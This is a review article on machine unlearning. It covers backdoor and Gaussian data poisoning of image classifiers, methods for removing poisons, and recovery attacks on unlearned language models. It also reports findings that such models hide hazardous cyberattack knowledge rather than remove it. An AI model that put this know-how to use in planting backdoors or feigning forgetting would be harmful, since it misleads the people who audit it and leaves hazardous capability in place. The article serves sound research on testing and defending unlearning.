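
Mohammadi Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, used the Gaussian score with the same model and dataset, ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. They found that the recommended noise did not suit their setup, so they reduced its variance from 0.32 to 0.062. Testers therefore have to tune the noise, and scores from studies with different noise levels are not directly comparable.

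They mainly wanted to know how long unlearning takes. They ranked the training images by a measure of how strongly each could have influenced the model, formed forget sets of 1,000 images from different parts of the ranking, and trained the model further on the rest. They counted how many passes the model needed to come within 5% of a retrained model on three measures, including the Gaussian score. Forget sets with more influential images took longer to unlearn.

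This result is more encouraging for continued training than the 2024 study's, in which continued training left the Gaussian trace on images essentially unchanged. But Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues allowed up to 25 passes after an original training of 150, and they searched for a good learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Pawelczyk's team allowed ten passes after an original 100 and used one fixed learning rate for continued training. Some of the failure his team observed may therefore come from the settings and the limit on passes. More passes would not help a developer much, though, if they used up the computation saved by not retraining.

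Ordinary data, like poisoned data, seems hard to remove. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) examines models that have unlearned clean data, making slight adversarial changes to their inputs at test time. The responses to these altered inputs can distinguish an unlearned model from a retrained one, even when the training data contains no poison.

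## Why the poisons persist, and whether the finding extends to knowledge and capabilities

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. Poisons may move a model's weights further than ordinary examples do, so a method limited to a small number of steps stops before it has moved them back. Poisons may also move the weights in directions that further training on clean data does not correct. The team tested both ideas on regression models, which have a single best set of weights for any dataset. Refitting such a model without some examples shows exactly how those examples changed it, without the randomness of training a deep network.

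### How far poisons move a model

To measure distance, they took a ResNet-18 trained on clean images and removed its last layer. The remaining network turns each CIFAR-10 picture into 4,096 numbers, and they trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on these numbers. They included 384 poisoned examples in the training data, refitted the classifier without them, and added up the absolute changes in the weights. Then they did the same with 384 random clean examples. Removing the poisons moved the weights much further, for both indiscriminate and targeted attacks.

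Some of the results on full networks fit this explanation. With noisy gradient descent on Gaussian-poisoned images, the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate kept falling with more passes, from 2.0% after six to 1.5% after ten. EUk did not improve with extra passes, but it retrains only the last three layers, so it could not have undone changes in earlier layers however long it ran.

Neither regression experiment included Gaussian poisons, though, and since these poisons hardly affect accuracy, there is no particular reason to think they move the weights far. This explanation therefore applies least to the study's most precise measurements of failed unlearning, which used Gaussian poisons.

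### Directions that clean data leaves alone

A linear model makes it easy to see why direction might matter. If the model has weights w and its error on an example (x, y) is (wᵀx − y)², the gradient of that error is

2(wᵀx − y) · x

In a linear model, the weight update from an example x is always a multiple of x. Training on clean examples can therefore change the weights only along directions in which those examples have a nonzero component. If a poison changes the weights along other directions, training on clean data will not undo that change.

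Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this on 10,000 synthetic examples of 1,000 numbers each. The first 50 numbers in an example had a variance of 1, and the other 950 had a variance of 0.0001. The team generated 1,000 indiscriminate poisons and worked out how the weights would have to move to undo them. This direction was almost at right angles to the one in which clean data pulled the weights. As a control, they removed 3,200 clean examples, enough that the weights had to move equally far.

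The design of the data made this outcome likely. In a linear regression, gradient descent corrects an error along any direction at a rate proportional to the variance of the data there. It is therefore about 10,000 times slower on the last 950 numbers than on the first 50, and whatever the poisons put in those 950 will stay. The control could hardly have come out the same way. Half its examples followed one rule and half another, and both rules used only the first 50 numbers. All 3,200 removed examples came from the second half, so removing them shifted the best fit from an even mixture of the two rules to roughly 74% of the first and 26% of the second, which training on clean data easily corrects. Real image collections may also have many directions with almost no variance, but the experiment gives no estimate of how many, or of how far real poisons exploit them.

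A weight hardly affects predictions on clean examples if the number it multiplies is nearly zero in all of them. A poison that changes such a weight could plant a backdoor, because the trigger makes that number larger, but it should do little harm to ordinary accuracy. The explanation therefore suits backdoors and Gaussian traces best. But the team tested it with an indiscriminate attack, which does lower ordinary accuracy. On ResNet-18, continued training on clean data had repaired much of that harm.

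### Using the poisons against themselves

Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method has to use the poisons if clean data cannot correct the weights. Gradient ascent does use them, but it ruined the image model's accuracy.

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, trace such failures to the resemblance between the forget set and the retain set. For a forget set of n examples drawn at random, they show that a retrained model's accuracy on the forget set and on new data will differ by ε or more with a probability of at most

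2 · exp(−2nε²)

A retrained CIFAR-10 model that gets 90% of new pictures right has at most a 4.7% chance of scoring outside the range of 85% to 95% on 750 forgotten ones. Gradient ascent still pushes up the error on the forgotten pictures, and since they look like all the others, the model gets worse at everything. The argument applies fairly directly to Gaussian poisons, which are randomly chosen pictures with correct labels and faint noise. It applies less well to indiscriminate poisons, which the attacker can alter without limit.

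In tests on CIFAR-10, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones and found that most gradient ascent runs either changed the model little or broke it. When the forget set was only ten random pictures, some runs appeared to succeed, but a developer would have had to know the right learning rate and when to stop. Gradient ascent raises the error on the poisons, which is a crude way to use the information they contain, so its failure does not refute the idea that unlearning needs them.

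### Methods built for corrupted data

Other researchers have had more success with poisons, though they mostly study a different situation, in which the developer has found only some of the corrupted examples. Goel and colleagues set up a benchmark for this in 2024, using an attack that adds a small pattern of white pixels to training pictures and labels them all as the same class. *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) reports that SCRUB and another established method failed on this benchmark until the developer had identified at least 80% of the poisoned examples. Selective Synaptic Dampening removed a significant share of the trigger's effect, but it lowered the model's accuracy by 5.68 percentage points on average and sometimes by as much as 20.

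This method does no further training. For each weight i, it estimates how important the weight is to the known poison, F(i), and to the training data as a whole, D(i). If F(i) is more than α times D(i), it multiplies the weight by

min(λ · D(i) / F(i), 1)

In dampening, α sets how readily weights are shrunk and λ sets how strongly. Methods that train on the retain set keep training the model on any poison the developer has missed. Dampening avoids this, and the missed examples are too few to change the average importance of each weight much.

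Schoepf and colleagues changed the estimate of importance so that it produces fewer extreme values, and added a search for good settings that doesn't require knowing how much poison there is. They tested the method on two image collections with 0.2%, 1% or 2% of the pictures poisoned, and with anywhere from one to all of the poisoned pictures identified. On average it healed 93.72% of the poison, meaning that the model again classified pictures with the trigger correctly. The older dampening method healed 83.41%, and full retraining 40.68%.

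Retraining does badly here because it removes only what the developer has found. Suppose an attacker poisons 1,000 of 50,000 pictures and the developer finds 300. The retrained model learns the trigger again from the other 700, and some attacks in the benchmark use only 100. A model retrained without the forget set would still have the backdoor, so the task is no longer to match that model. In the terms of Triantafillou and colleagues, Schoepf's team is removing a behaviour, while Pawelczyk's team tested the removal of listed examples.

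Selective Synaptic Dampening had failed for Pawelczyk and colleagues, who attributed this to their more adversarial attacks. That is reasonable for the targeted attack, which an optimiser tailors to a particular picture. For Gaussian poisoning, a likelier reason is that the poisoned examples share no pattern. When every poisoned picture has white pixels in the same corner, the model's response to them may come to depend on a small group of weights, which the method can find and shrink. Random noise differs from picture to picture, so there may be no such group to find. Neither team tested its preferred method against the other's attacks, and the results are compatible. Some backdoors can be removed with modest drawbacks, even when only some of the poisoned examples have been identified, but a developer can infer little from this about removing more diffuse traces.

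### From poisons to capabilities

All of this concerns small classifiers. Yoon and colleagues connect it to language models through "derived capabilities", their term for abilities that a model plausibly owes to certain training data and that extend beyond the examples themselves. A backdoor is one such capability, and so is mathematical skill that a model learned from another company's worked solutions, used without permission. If that company demands deletion, the developer can easily make the model refuse the original problems. Yoon and colleagues argue that it matters more whether the model still solves new problems that a model retrained without the solutions could not, because that would show that the data still influence it.

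If a model retrained without the forget set can solve the new problems, a correctly unlearned model should too. A developer who wants the skill removed anyway is making a policy decision that can't be derived from any forget set.

Yoon and colleagues accept that suppressing an output is often enough for that purpose. If a hosted chatbot never reveals a customer's address, she is protected from the main risk. The difference matters when someone else obtains the weights or the developer keeps modifying them. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which a little further training, or storing the weights at lower precision, exposed material that a model had supposedly unlearned. They want researchers to run the same recovery tests on a retrained model. Where retraining is too expensive, they suggest using a smaller model or a version saved before the disputed data was added.

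The poisoning results are only indirect evidence about capabilities. Nothing else in the training data teaches a model to react to "Disney", so retraining without the poison removes the backdoor completely, and testers know what successful unlearning would look like. They have no such standard for a skill such as hacking. If a method cannot remove the trace of 750 listed pictures, there is little reason to trust it to remove such a skill, but direct tests on language models are better evidence.

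### Recovering what a model was told to forget

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, compared six unlearning methods on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. The team, from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, presented the results on 30 November in Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026). They first trained the model on TOFU's 200 invented authors, then used each method to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them.

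Gupta and colleagues scored the methods partly by TOFU's Forget Quality, which compares an unlearned model with a reference model never trained on the authors to be forgotten, based on how likely each finds right and wrong answers. The score is the p-value of a statistical test, so it shrinks as the number of questions grows, even if the mismatch between the models stays the same. Three of the four methods that change the weights scored between 0.919 and 0.999 throughout. Pawelczyk's in-context unlearning scored 0.405 with 2 authors to forget, 0.088 with 10 and 0.006 with 20. Gupta and colleagues describe this as a collapse, but the number of questions also rose, from 40 at the smallest size to 400 at the largest. By the test's standard formula, the three scores correspond to mismatches of about 0.2, 0.12 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. In-context unlearning never matched the reference model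 as well as the best methods did, but these scores don't show that it got worse with more authors.

The team then tried to recover the facts about two forgotten authors from the four models with changed weights. A separate language model reworded each question in several styles and tried again when an attempt failed. Another model judged how much of the true answer each reply revealed, and scores above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 counted as successes. The attacks succeeded 72.8% to 84.3% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 87.5% for what the team calls the unprotected base model, presumably the model before unlearning.

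Nobody can tell how much of the success behind these rates is guesswork, because there is no rate for a model that never trained on the two authors. In the team's illustration, the attack gets a model to output that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A model with no training data about him might well give the same answer. The low threshold and the repeated attempts also favour lucky guesses. A person who checked ten of the replies found that the judge had classified seven correctly, counted two wrong answers as leaks and missed one real leak.

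*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises the related objection that many recovery tests often add information to the model, so a tester cannot tell whether the model retained the information or gained it from the test. The paper also criticises multiple-choice scores because they can depend on accidental cues.

A study of hazardous knowledge published on 23 November 2026 avoids much of this problem by looking inside the models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget text useful for cyberattacks. They tested the models on the 1,987 multiple-choice questions in the cybersecurity part of the WMDP benchmark. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the main figures. Some of the models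 scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when asked to pick a letter. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the full text of the four answers. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had been able to answer before.

Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". As 凤凰网 explains, some models, including those trained with gradient ascent, work out the answer in their middle layers and suppress it just before the output. Takashiro and colleagues similarly found models that only appeared to forget. In other models, text about cybersecurity triggers a disturbance that scrambles the internal computation. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, so unlearning had apparently installed something much like the backdoors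 that people hope to remove with it. The methods that look best on the ordinary exam tend to cause this kind of disturbance.

When the researchers cancelled one internal effect of the unlearning in models from two of the methods, the share of questions with the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. The change supplied no facts about cybersecurity, so the answers must have been in the weights already. This is stronger evidence than the finding that 14 of the 23 models kept most of their answers, because a model that had never seen the forgotten texts would still get some questions right from general knowledge of programming. The other nine models did not keep most of their answers on this measure, but that does not establish that their knowledge is gone.

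None of these studies tested the largest models. Gupta and colleagues used one with three billion parameters. A model in the Anthropic study has about 460,000 neurons, as many as an open model with seven or eight billion parameters. Removal could well be harder in a much larger model, which has probably been trained on the same fact in more places and can infer more from what remains.

### Guarantees, and choosing the data first

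Pawelczyk and colleagues call for unlearning methods with either better tests or proofs. The usual form of proof borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one record. It requires that for every set S of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ

and the same with the two models exchanged. Since S can be the set of models that some test flags, the guarantee covers every test, including those that nobody has invented yet. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.0001, a test that wrongly flags 1% of retrained models can flag at most 1.66% of unlearned ones.

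Such proofs exist mainly for convex models, such as linear and logistic regression, which have no separate valleys of low error where training can get stuck. Training on the retain set moves the old model towards the one retraining would have produced, and random noise in the updates masks the remaining difference. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues note that these methods use no ascent steps. Noisy gradient descent, the best performer against Gaussian poisons on images, has the same form, but a deep network is not convex, so the proofs do not apply to it. One recent method offers a guarantee for deep networks, but it requires storing complete earlier versions of the model or doing a great deal of extra computation.

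A proof also covers only the examples on the list, not copies of the same fact elsewhere or poison that the developer has not found. Pawelczyk and colleagues add that other researchers have found ways to attack unlearning systems even when the guarantee holds.

Pawelczyk now works on data curation, which addresses the problem before training. He says his group aims to understand "how data drives model behavior at scale" and to use that understanding to steer AI systems. He argues that small models for devices with little computing power need well-chosen data, and that the web contains only a limited amount of varied, high-quality text. He also argues that training on web text indiscriminately leads models to repeat private information and harmful content.

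Choosing data well requires knowing how particular data affect a model, which developers can test directly by training once with the data and once without. *Train Once, Answer All*, which Pawelczyk presented with Sebastian Bordt at ICLR 2026, is about running many such experiments in a single training run. Data attribution means estimating how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, by Karchmer, Neel and Pawelczyk (NeurIPS 2025), is about letting others check such estimates with little computation. Reliable attribution could also help a developer draw up a forget set after an attack.

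A developer who filters hazardous texts out of the training data does not have to remove them from the model later, though the model may still infer some of their content. But filtering cannot help when a customer asks for deletion a year after training, because her record was legitimate data when the developer used it.
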